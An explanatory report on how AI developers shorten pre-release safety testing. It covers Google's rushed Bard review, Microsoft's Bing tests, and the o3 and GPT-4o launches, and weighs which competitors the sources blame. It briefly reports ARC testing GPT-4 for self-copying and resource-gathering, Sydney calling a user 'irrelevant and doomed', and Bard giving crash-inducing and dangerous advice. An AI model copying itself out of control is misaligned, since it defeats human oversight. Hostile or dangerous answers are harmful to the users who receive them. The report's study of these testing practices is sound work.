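# Which competitors are blamed when AI companies shorten safety testing before a release

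## How safety testing before release works, and what can shorten it

Companies that develop large AI models usually check them for dangerous abilities, misuse and failures before releasing them to the public. They mostly decide for themselves how long this testing lasts. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, reporters and people inside the companies have described releases where testers had only days to work, managers hurried an internal review, or a model went on sale before its safety report was published. Many of these accounts give competition as the reason, but they differ on whether the competitor is another American company or a Chinese one such as DeepSeek. This matters for policy because American law has much more power over a rush among American companies than over pressure from a company in China.

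Two OpenAI models show the scale of the change. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launching GPT-4. Two years later, some testers of o3, a model built to reason through problems step by step, had less than a week, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. The six months cover all of OpenAI's safety work before the launch, including fixes, while the week covers only the time between testers receiving a near-final model and its release. But GPT-4's testers also had up to six months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, so most of the gap remains when only testing time is compared.

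### The steps of a release

Testing starts with a model that resembles the one customers will get. This is hard to supply because engineers keep adjusting a model after it has learned from a large body of text, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. They save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Testers who take an early checkpoint can begin sooner, but they may miss abilities that arrive later. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, worked with early versions of GPT-4 when it tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and gather resources without human help. ARC found those versions ineffective at this, but it never had the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, both of which mattered for the task.

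The dispute over testing checkpoints resurfaced with o3. A former technical employee called the practice bad, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a summary of the Financial Times report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also describes the trade-off. A longer window gives testers more time, but over about four weeks a model may change so much that the version they tested no longer matches the released one. Testers lose time at this step when training runs late and the launch date does not move.

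The developer's own staff then look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking. Standard question sets are quick to run. Finding out how far a determined person could push these abilities takes longer, because staff have to assemble specialist material, train the model further on it (fine-tuning) and bring in experts. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but according to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that it had run them only on older, less capable models. A company can save a good deal of time by dropping the slow tests, without moving a deadline.

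Outside testers usually work alongside the company's staff or after them. They include METR, a research nonprofit that grew out of ARC's testing team, Apollo Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They can usually put questions to the model and read its answers but cannot examine its inner workings. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with one to three weeks of access can try basic prompts and existing public tests, which reveal obvious weaknesses. They usually lack the time to design new tests, build the software that lets a model use tools on long tasks, or repeat a test that failed for a trivial reason. With longer access, they can do all of this and run tests enough times to tell a real result from chance.

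A short test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. METR reported that o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, did no better than the best public model METR had evaluated, but added that it could not confidently set an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic has also given outside testers little time. They had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, as Charnock and colleagues note, and about the same or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

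When testers find a problem, the developer has to fix it and test again. It may retrain the model to refuse certain requests, or add filters that block dangerous answers. For GPT-4, now seen as an example of patient testing, OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts and went through several rounds of adversarial testing and fixes. It began recruiting the experts in August 2022, when training ended. OpenAI's staff ran their adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release, but the company had tested several similar versions in the preceding months. Those earlier rounds mattered because some problems take longer than a week to find. One person familiar with the GPT-4 tests said that they revealed dangerous capabilities only after two months, Windows Central reported. A developer short of time can fix a problem and skip the second round of testing, but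 then nobody knows whether the fix works.

Someone must then approve the release. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing models for severe risks. In the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI reported that the group had reviewed the results and found that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of the three risk categories the framework tracks. Such a review can lose its value if the results arrive the night before the release or if executives have already announced the date.

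Last, the developer writes a safety report, also called a system card or model card, that describes the tests, the model's limits and its risks. The report should be ready at launch, but it is the easiest part of the work to postpone because customers can use the model without it.

### Three things that news reports call a rush

When a testing window is shortened, testers have fewer days with the model, and they are the best witnesses to this because they know when their access began and ended. They can still do as much work in fewer days if more people share it or if part of it is automated. OpenAI defended its o3 schedule in roughly this way. The Decoder reports that the company pointed to automated tests, and that Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, spoke of a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation helps most with tests that already exist, and it is less clear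 that it can replace the weeks an expert spends working out what to test. Testing earlier in development can also make up for a short final window. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's code for general-purpose models, treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life.

Rushing or overruling an internal review is different from shortening the tests, and outsiders can rarely see it happen. The tests may have run in full, but the people deciding on the release may have had only a few hours to read the results, or they may have rejected the reviewers' advice to delay. Outsiders learn of this from employees, often former ones, who may remember the meeting accurately but also have a grievance against the people who ran it.

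A late or missing safety report does not prove that a company cut its testing short, though readers tend to take it that way. Reporters often write about these reports because this is the easiest of the failings to establish, since anyone can look for the document on the company's website. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) noted that Google had still published no model card on 9 April. Google DeepMind told the reporters that it had run its tests before release and that the report was "forthcoming". If this was true, the testing may have been complete and only the report late. OpenAI, by contrast, published a system card for o3 on launch day, although some testers said they had only days to test the model.

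A missing report is a problem in itself, because without it the public can't check whether the testing was thin. In Google's case, the public had only the company's word. Google also did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

### The promises against which critics judge a rush

Critics who accuse a company of rushing usually hold it to one of three sets of voluntary commitments. The earliest dates from 21 July 2023, when seven companies made promises to the Biden administration: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The White House's text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits them to internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and to publishing a report on every significant new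 release. The promises apply only to models more powerful overall than any available at the time, including GPT-4, so a company can argue that they don't cover a smaller model.

In October 2023 the G7 governments followed with the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It covers all advanced systems and is more specific about when to test. Developers should test at several checkpoints, "in particular before deployment", using methods that include independent outside testing, and should publish a transparency report for each significant release.

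The third set of commitments came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and Elon Musk's xAI, which had not been one of the White House seven. They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to hold back any model they could not keep below those thresholds, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. They also promised to be open about how they did this, except where it involved sensitive commercial information.

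None of these texts sets a minimum number of days for testing. A company could test a model for three days, release it on the fourth and still comply with the wording of all three. The White House and G7 texts also set no deadline for publishing a report, so a company that publishes weeks late has some room to deny that it broke its word. The safety frameworks that companies wrote after Seoul have not solved the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve of them, describes commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to determine whether a company has kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54 per cent on the reviewers' scale, three times the median.

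Under the EU code of July 2025, signatories should give outside testers at least 20 business days for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. The code came too late to be a standard for GPT-4o or o3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released two months after the code, and Charnock and colleagues' figures show that its outside testers had well under 20 business days.

### The causes a source can name

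People who describe a rushed release may attribute it to any of the following, and often to several at once:

- **A domestic rival**, a competitor owned in the same country as the developer. For OpenAI this would be Google, Meta, Anthropic or xAI.
- **A foreign rival**, which in practice nearly always means a Chinese company.
- **Unnamed competition.** Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn of a "competitive rush to dominate the field", and a reader can fill in whichever competitor he likes.
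- **Investors**, who may want a product or revenue before they commit more money.
- **A fixed launch date.** OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party for its model GPT-4o before the safety team had run its tests, Windows Central reported.
- **Customer demand**, including promises the company has made to business clients.
- **Politics.** Nolan and Kahn mention the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation as one possible reason why companies were retreating from their safety promises.

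The reason someone gives for shortened testing is evidence of the real cause, but its reliability depends on who gives it. Testers know how many days they had, but may not know why the launch date was chosen, because other people chose it. The executives who set the date know why, but they have a reason to blame competitors, since that sounds better than saying investors were waiting. A former employee may have been present when the decision was made, but may also want to justify leaving.

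One cause of shortened testing can also lead to another. A team may miss its second round of tests because the launch date is fixed, and the company may have fixed that date to get ahead of a rival's announcement. The team will then blame the date and the executives will blame the rival, and both will be right. Fear of competition can even lead a company to take longer. OpenAI said it spent six months on GPT-4 partly because it worried about a race that lowers safety standards. The forecasters it hired predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that danger, but OpenAI launched in March anyway.

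When news articles retell another outlet's story without new sources, they can change which competitors are named, so readers may blame different companies depending on which article they read. For example, two articles summarise the same Financial Times report on o3. The Decoder says OpenAI was trying to keep pace with its American rivals Meta, Google and xAI, while Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* links the rush to competition from "new Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek".

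## Google's rush to answer ChatGPT, 2022–2023

Google's chatbot Bard is the earliest of these cases. Employees, reporters and government lawyers all attribute Google's hurry to OpenAI's ChatGPT or to Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and built its technology into the Bing search engine. They disagree about how much Google's safety checks suffered. None of the main reports gives the number of days testers had with Bard, so most of the evidence concerns the internal review.

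### From ChatGPT to Bard in sixteen weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had LaMDA, a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT, but had offered it to only a small number of people. *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (The New York Times, 2023) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided within nine days of ChatGPT's release to get a set of AI products ready at once.

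Four employees of Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had spent weeks preparing a presentation for a meeting on product safety with the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives. On a Friday in December 2022, Walker told them that the agenda had changed and they would need new slides. He now had to persuade the council to drop its usual caution. The council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut and went through plans for products that Google hoped to show at its conference in May, according to slides that The New York Times described in January 2023, in an article republished by the Khaleej Times.

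In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red", meaning that the threat from ChatGPT took priority over other work. They had a memo and an audio recording showing that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google reassigned teams from its research division, its Trust and Safety department and elsewhere to develop and release AI products until the May conference. Some of the people who normally dealt with harmful uses of Google's products were therefore helping to launch new products, though Grant and Metz don't say how many.

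Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had spent little time at the company since giving up their daily roles in 2019. In December 2022, at Pichai's invitation, they held several meetings with executives, reviewed the AI strategy and approved plans to add more chatbot features to the search engine. By January, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products and demonstrate a search engine with a chatbot during 2023. That month its parent company, Alphabet, announced about 12,000 job cuts. At least three of those laid off worked on responsible AI, including the team's head of governance and programs.

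Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Mollman (2023) wrote in Fortune that week that the speed of the launch caught Google off guard. Google announced Bard the same month and opened it to some users on 21 March, six weeks after the Bing chatbot and just under sixteen weeks after ChatGPT.

### How Google sped up its reviews

The clearest evidence that Google changed its reviews comes from slides The New York Times saw in January. Google had set up a fast-track process, the "Green Lane", in which it pressed the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. It also planned to find ways for the teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in a release.

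These measures weaken a review in different ways. Under a faster approval process, the same people have less time to check the product. Self-review leaves the checking to people who want their product to ship. Recalibrating the acceptable risk changes what counts as a pass, so a product can still be released after testers find a serious problem, however much time they have.

The slides show what Google planned, and the Times noted that the consequences were not yet clear. For the chatbot in its search engine, Google's priorities were getting facts right, ensuring safety and getting rid of misinformation. For other products, it set a lower bar. It aimed to curb hate, toxicity, danger and misinformation, for example by blocking certain words, but not to prevent them altogether. Google was loosening its standards when, according to an analysis it had compiled, its tools were already worse than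 OpenAI's at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content. The figures for OpenAI in that analysis came from OpenAI itself.

Walker took the new policy to the review council. He told its executives that Pichai was pushing hard for releases and that they should fast-track AI projects, according to an April 2023 New York Times report, which Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards. The Times learned of the exchange from a recording in which Jen Gennai, who had been in the room, described it to her staff. Gennai ran the Responsible Innovation group, whose job was to uphold Google's AI principles.

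Gennai also told her own group in December that it might have to compromise. Bloomberg described the meeting in an investigation that drew on internal documents and 18 current and former Google workers. Insurance Journal reprinted the investigation as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google scores its products in several categories to measure whether they are ready for the public. In some, such as child safety, engineers still had to reach 100 per cent. But Gennai said that for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", and that this could be enough for a launch.

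The remark has probably become well known because sources rarely put a number on a lower standard. It was a suggestion made in a meeting, and Bloomberg doesn't report whether Google adopted the figure or how Bard scored. Bloomberg also doesn't explain how Google calculates the scores, so it is hard to tell how much more bias a product at 80 per cent would show than one at 99.

There may also have been less review for Green Lane to shorten than the slides suggest, because many teams could launch a product without requesting a review. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, the cloud division's products and customer deals, and sensitive areas such as biometrics or children.

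Google's ethics staff had already lost much of their power to resist a rush by the time ChatGPT appeared, so competition was not the only reason they were weak. More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that the turning point came when Google pushed out the leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. Google then promised to double the team that studied AI ethics, but one former employee said that managers still routinely discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work".

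The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that in late January 2023, six current and former employees of Google and Meta described pressure to move faster that could override safety concerns. At Meta, the pressure came partly from employees, one of whom said that colleagues had shared memos urging the company to speed up its approval process for AI.

### The dispute over the Bard review

Google asked employees to test Bard before the launch, and they found serious faults. One called it "a pathological liar" in an internal discussion. Another asked it how to land a plane and regularly received advice that would lead to a crash. A third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

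In March, two reviewers from Gennai's group submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that the reviewers recommended blocking the release, and that Gennai removed this recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources likewise said she overruled her team's finding that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm.

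Gennai gave a different account. She told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not solely hers. She said she had passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with continued training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

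Gennai's replies do not contradict the central claim that two of her reviewers wanted to stop the launch. She disputes what she did to their document and who made the decision. Her account is partly compatible with that of the Times's sources. If she removed the recommendation and then sent the document to senior leaders, they may have approved Bard without knowing that the reviewers had advised against it, even if the document listed more risks. Neither article establishes what the leaders knew.

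Google called Bard an "experiment", and employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the shortcomings of a product with that label. By Gennai's account, the label also meant that the reviewers had no say in whether Google released Bard.

Google's defenders have a reasonable case too. Some employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google said it had limited the release because of the internal debates, so the critics seem to have affected how Bard was launched, even if they didn't stop it. Some staff also argued that the public should get new technology early because users' feedback improves it faster. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw positive changes from the code red. Another former employee said that Google's engineers could find it hard to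 get access to the company's best models before then.

The comparison with other chatbots is the weakest part of this defence. In March 2023 the obvious competitor was Bing, whose users had been reporting hostile replies since February. Bard could therefore be safer than Bing and still give dangerous advice. The defenders also offered no test results, while the critics could cite specific answers about planes and diving.

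Employees told Bloomberg that the pace left too little time to study potential harms. But the best-documented failing is that Google released Bard even though testers and reviewers had concluded it wasn't ready. More testing time would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on the results.

### Microsoft's hurry began before ChatGPT

Microsoft, Google's main competitor in search, was taking similar risks. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that ChatGPT's success had made both companies more willing to bend the ethical guidelines they had built up over the years. The newspaper drew on accounts from 15 current and former employees of the two companies and on internal documents.

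Microsoft, however, had started hurrying earlier. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and in the summer of 2022 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. About ten months before Bard's launch, and about half a year before ChatGPT's, ethicists and other employees had already written that a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking.

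Microsoft had an Office of Responsible AI, but five current and former employees said the company did not consistently enforce or follow its guidelines. Three people involved said ethics experts working on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had used to build its systems. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team, once among its largest groups of technology ethicists, to other parts of the company. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team as it raced to launch. After the launch they documented further concerns, including that users might take the chatbot for a human. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March.

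Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, denied that the company had been careless. She said experts from across the company had worked on Bing, key people had access to the training data, and hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Microsoft had also linked the chatbot to search results to make it more accurate. She said six years of work on ethics had let the company "move nimbly and thoughtfully".

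In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that the lead is sometimes a matter of weeks. He wrote this after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, so the email doesn't explain the decision to launch, but it shows how a senior employee justified haste to his colleagues. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, argued for testing in public. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," he told Axios in February 2023, as quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

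OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of releasing a Bing chatbot based on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Business Standard summarised. After the launch, Microsoft had to restrict the chatbot's responses because it gave inaccurate and biased answers. But OpenAI had itself contributed to the hurry by giving Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before opening ChatGPT to the public, while Microsoft was still integrating OpenAI's models into Bing.

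Unlike Google, Microsoft had little to protect in search and a lot to gain from a new kind of search engine, because Bing was a distant second. Its early start looks more like an attempt to overtake Google than a response to something Google had released.

### The Bing test in India

Microsoft tried out a chatbot on users in India before the February launch, and warnings about its behaviour appeared on the company's own support forum. On 23 November 2022 a user named Deepa Gupta wrote there that the chatbot, called Sydney, had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled those American users received three months later. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, Semafor reported, and the customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what product the complaint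 was about.

A Microsoft spokeswoman, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models". She said the company had begun testing it in India in late 2020.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence in its approach to safety, later alleged that Microsoft had tested an early version of the new Bing in India without approval from the joint Microsoft-OpenAI safety board that was supposed to review models before their release. According to Windows Central, The Wall Street Journal has since given a similar account, in which the test used the unreleased GPT-4. The New Yorker also gave a similar account in an April 2026 investigation that drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine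 found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

Microsoft first denied the allegation through its spokesman Frank Shaw. It later confirmed the test, Madhyamam reports. Roulston's earlier statement doesn't settle which model the Indian users had, because a feature that began on older models in 2020 could have moved to GPT-4 by late 2022.

Microsoft breached procedure more clearly than Google was reported to have done with Bard. Microsoft let the public use a model before the responsible board had cleared it, whereas Google's senior leaders received at least some version of the risk evaluation before they approved the launch. But the episode is weak evidence that competition causes such breaches. If Gupta's complaint concerned the same test, Microsoft had begun that test before ChatGPT came out, so it could not have been responding to ChatGPT's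 success.

### OpenAI or Microsoft?

Reports differ on which American company pushed Google to hurry. In the first months, journalists mostly named OpenAI. Fortune (2023), for instance, wrote in March that ChatGPT's debut had forced Google to "rush to market" with Bard. Later accounts gave Microsoft more prominence, partly because Bing had launched by then and partly because some speakers had an interest in Google's search business.

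In October 2023, the United States Department of Justice was suing Google for illegally dominating online search, and it used the company's late start in chatbots as evidence. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) describes the department's argument that Google had long had the talent and technology to offer AI search but held back for fear of losing its monopoly. The department said Google stopped hesitating and declared a code red once Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and plans for Bing became public.

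Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that the company had waited for safety reasons. He said Google had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to put the technology in front of users because of concerns about factuality and toxicity. Reporting from before the trial gives his account some support. Three people with knowledge of the process told The New York Times that Google had judged Meena, a similar chatbot it announced in 2020, too risky to release.

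Both sides had a stake in how the delay was explained. The department needed to show that Google had harmed consumers, and keeping an AI product off the market would count as harm. Google needed an innocent explanation. That explanation fits the years before ChatGPT better than March 2023, when Google released Bard even though its own reviewers still worried about false and harmful answers. If the department was right, though, what employees experienced as a rush was partly the end of a delay that had protected Google's profits.

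The department's emphasis on Microsoft doesn't fit the dates very well. Google declared its code red in December 2022, about two months before Bing's chatbot appeared, and the internal memo and recording from that month concern ChatGPT. OpenAI's product explains the start of the rush better than Microsoft's. Bing probably added to the pressure in the last six weeks before Bard opened, because it applied the same technology to search, Google's main business. The two explanations are hard to separate, since Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and Bing ran on OpenAI's models.

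In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton also emphasized Microsoft's role in Google's rush. Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, had joined Google in 2013 when it bought his company, and he resigned so that he could speak freely about the dangers of the technology. He told The New York Times that until the previous year Google had been a "proper steward", careful not to release something that might cause harm. He said Google was now racing to deploy the same kind of technology as Microsoft, which had challenged Google's core business by adding a chatbot to Bing (copy of the interview at 1lurer.am, 2023). He thought the competition between the companies might be impossible to stop.

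Hinton did not blame Google, although readers have often taken this statement as an insider's criticism of the company. "Google has acted very responsibly," he said when he left, as quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. The two statements are consistent if he thought that any company in Google's position would have had to respond. Neither is about the review of Bard, so they add nothing to what Gennai's colleagues said about it, but they show that a senior scientist at Google also thought an American competitor had ended the company's caution.

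Pichai rejected this description. In a May 2023 Financial Times article, he complained that some people had tried to reduce the moment to "just a competitive AI race" and wrote that the only race that mattered was to build AI responsibly, PYMNTS reported. This is hard to reconcile with the December memo and recording, in which Google was reorganising to respond to ChatGPT.

The threat to Google's advertising revenue was part of the explanation from the beginning. Advertising had brought in more than 80 per cent of Google's revenue in the year before ChatGPT, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. "Google has a business model issue," Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who runs a competing startup, told Grant and Metz. Losing search users would have threatened most of Google's income, a more serious problem than the embarrassment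 of falling behind OpenAI in AI research. This helps to explain why Google changed course within days after holding back its chatbots for years.

The New York Times reports of December 2022, January 2023 and April 2023 don't mention a Chinese competitor, and neither do Bloomberg's investigation or Alba and Nylen's article on the trial. The smaller competitors that the Times named, including Perplexity.ai, You.com and Neeva, were also American. The only Asian company in Bloomberg's account is Samsung, a South Korean phone maker and Google customer that was reportedly considering switching the search engine on its devices to Bing.

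## OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 launches in 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, and o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September. Employees complained that both came out too early. Those who explained the timing of GPT-4o to Fortune blamed Google, which had itself hurried because of OpenAI in 2022 and 2023. The person who explained the hurry over o1 attributed it mainly to a search for investors.

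Most of what the public knows about GPT-4o's testing comes from two investigations. The Washington Post published the first in July 2024, and the Sun Journal reprinted it. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) appeared in Fortune on 1 October and is based on interviews with current and former employees and others familiar with the company.

The Wall Street Journal covered the same launch a few days before Fortune. Readers were discussing its article by 27 September in Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), a forum thread named after the article. According to Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024), the Journal reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns that it needed more testing and was too risky to deploy. Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that parts of their timeline had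 already appeared in the Journal and said that multiple sources had confirmed them independently, although both publications may have spoken to some of the same people.

### The tests before the launch

The testers knew weeks ahead that they would be short of time. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, told the Post that he had raised the problem in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests of the final model turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

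The team then rehearsed the tests so it could start as soon as it received the model. It booked human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, so the company was rushing a new procedure. Many employees expected the model to pass but objected to OpenAI treating the tests as an afterthought, for example by planning the launch party before testing began.

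The two investigations give different lengths for the tests. The Post reported that testers squeezed them into a single week, while a source told Kahn and colleagues that teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. These may be the same period, because OpenAI launched GPT-4o on a Monday and the nine days before it were one working week plus the weekends on either side. The figures may also cover different work, because the Post described the tests for catastrophic risks and Fortune's source spoke of safety assessments in general.

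The accounts disagree more seriously about whether the testers finished. The preparedness representative admitted that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete the tests. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI launched GPT-4o before it had entirely finished or verified its safety testing, when the safety team had only a preliminary assessment that the model was safe. Both accounts could be nearly right if the team had run every test but not checked all the results. In that case, the representative was defending only the running of the tests, which is easier to speed up than checking the results. Staff can finish prepared tests sooner by working through the night, but they are more likely to misread the results when tired.

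According to a source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues, safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them, over the objections of OpenAI's commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. Her refusal is compatible with the plan she agreed to in April. That plan may even have made it easier to refuse, since OpenAI would have a tested model to launch whatever the results.

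The fallback plan is the strongest point in OpenAI's favour, but other outlets tend to omit it when they summarise the Post's article. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* both leave it out. However, the plan could protect users only if the tests found a problem in time. A hurried team is more likely to miss a problem, and OpenAI would then have had no reason to switch to the earlier version.

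Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests and would allow more time in future. The preparedness representative also defended the tests, but he said the team's reaction afterwards was "Let's not do it again" and that OpenAI was rethinking its whole approach.

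Held also pointed out that OpenAI had withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The Decoder reported that ongoing safety tests would delay the new voice feature until the autumn, and took the delay as a further sign of the rush. It could equally be a sign of caution, since OpenAI kept the feature from the public while testing it. The company had already demonstrated voice interaction at the launch on 13 May, so it could compete for attention without releasing everything it had shown. It could also have demonstrated the rest of GPT-4o that day and given the testers several more weeks before releasing it.

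### Google's conference and the launch date

The Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the May date and that critics accused them of putting commercial interests ahead of safety, but it did not name a competitor as the reason. Kahn and colleagues named Google. Their sources said OpenAI knew that Google would present new AI features and preview a powerful model similar to GPT-4o at its developer conference, Google I/O, on 14 May. OpenAI scheduled its own live launch for the day before to draw attention away from Google and to stop people from thinking that Google was pulling ahead.

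These accounts are compatible. The Post's sources mostly described the pressure on the safety team, while some of Fortune's sources also claimed to know what the company was trying to achieve with the launch.

Reporting from before the launch supports the connection with Google. 9to5Google's *OpenAI to launch its AI-powered search engine a day before Google I/O* (2024) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI planned to present a rival to Google Search the day before the conference. The report was wrong about the product, but OpenAI did hold a launch that day.

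A one-day gap is good evidence that OpenAI picked 13 May because of Google, but it gives little indication of how much testing time was lost. The testers lost a few days if OpenAI would otherwise have launched a week later, or months if it had been planning an autumn launch. Kahn and colleagues don't say when GPT-4o would have come out if Google had held no conference.

OpenAI denies that a competitor had anything to do with it, and told Kahn and colleagues that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. This is hard to reconcile with what its preparedness representative said in July. In April, he was already worried about finishing the tests in time, although his team did not yet have the final model, and he arranged for a substitute in case the model failed. If the company had been waiting until the model was ready, the team could have asked for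 a later date.

The representative's account undermines OpenAI's claim about readiness, but it doesn't show that competition with Google determined the date, since leaders can fix a date for many reasons. The evidence that it did comes from anonymous sources and the timing of the launch. Google's I/O conference is still a better explanation than any other in these reports. It opened on 14 May, so a launch on 15 May would have been too late to upstage it, which accounts for both the exact day and Murati's insistence that the date could not move.

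Neither investigation names a Chinese company among OpenAI's competitors, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an article about competition with China in the same month as the Post's report.

### The persuasion score

The only specific risk OpenAI is said to have missed in GPT-4o is persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to do something. A persuasive model could help someone spread a conspiracy theory or influence voters. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk in this category. The rating mattered because the company had said it would not release any model that presented a "high" or "critical" risk on any of its safety measures.

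After the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold, according to a source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues. The researcher told others at the company that the model might be a "high" risk. If so, OpenAI had released a model that it should have withheld under its own rules.

OpenAI stood by its "medium" rating, replying that the tests done after the launch had a methodological flaw and that their higher ratings did not reflect the model's real risk. The company thereby confirmed that later tests had produced higher ratings, so the dispute is about whether those tests were sound.

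OpenAI may well be right about the flaw. Measurements of how far a model changes people's minds can depend on the topic, the participants and what the model is compared with. But Kahn and colleagues don't report what the flaw was, so outsiders can't judge the explanation. The claim that GPT-4o was a high risk is no better supported. It comes from one source describing a colleague's finding, and the colleague said only that the model "might" be high risk.

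The company also said it was confident in its assessment because hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May. That is reasonable evidence against dangers that everyone would notice, such as a wave of cyberattacks, but much weaker evidence about persuasion. People misled by a chatbot rarely know it, and OpenAI would have no obvious way of counting them.

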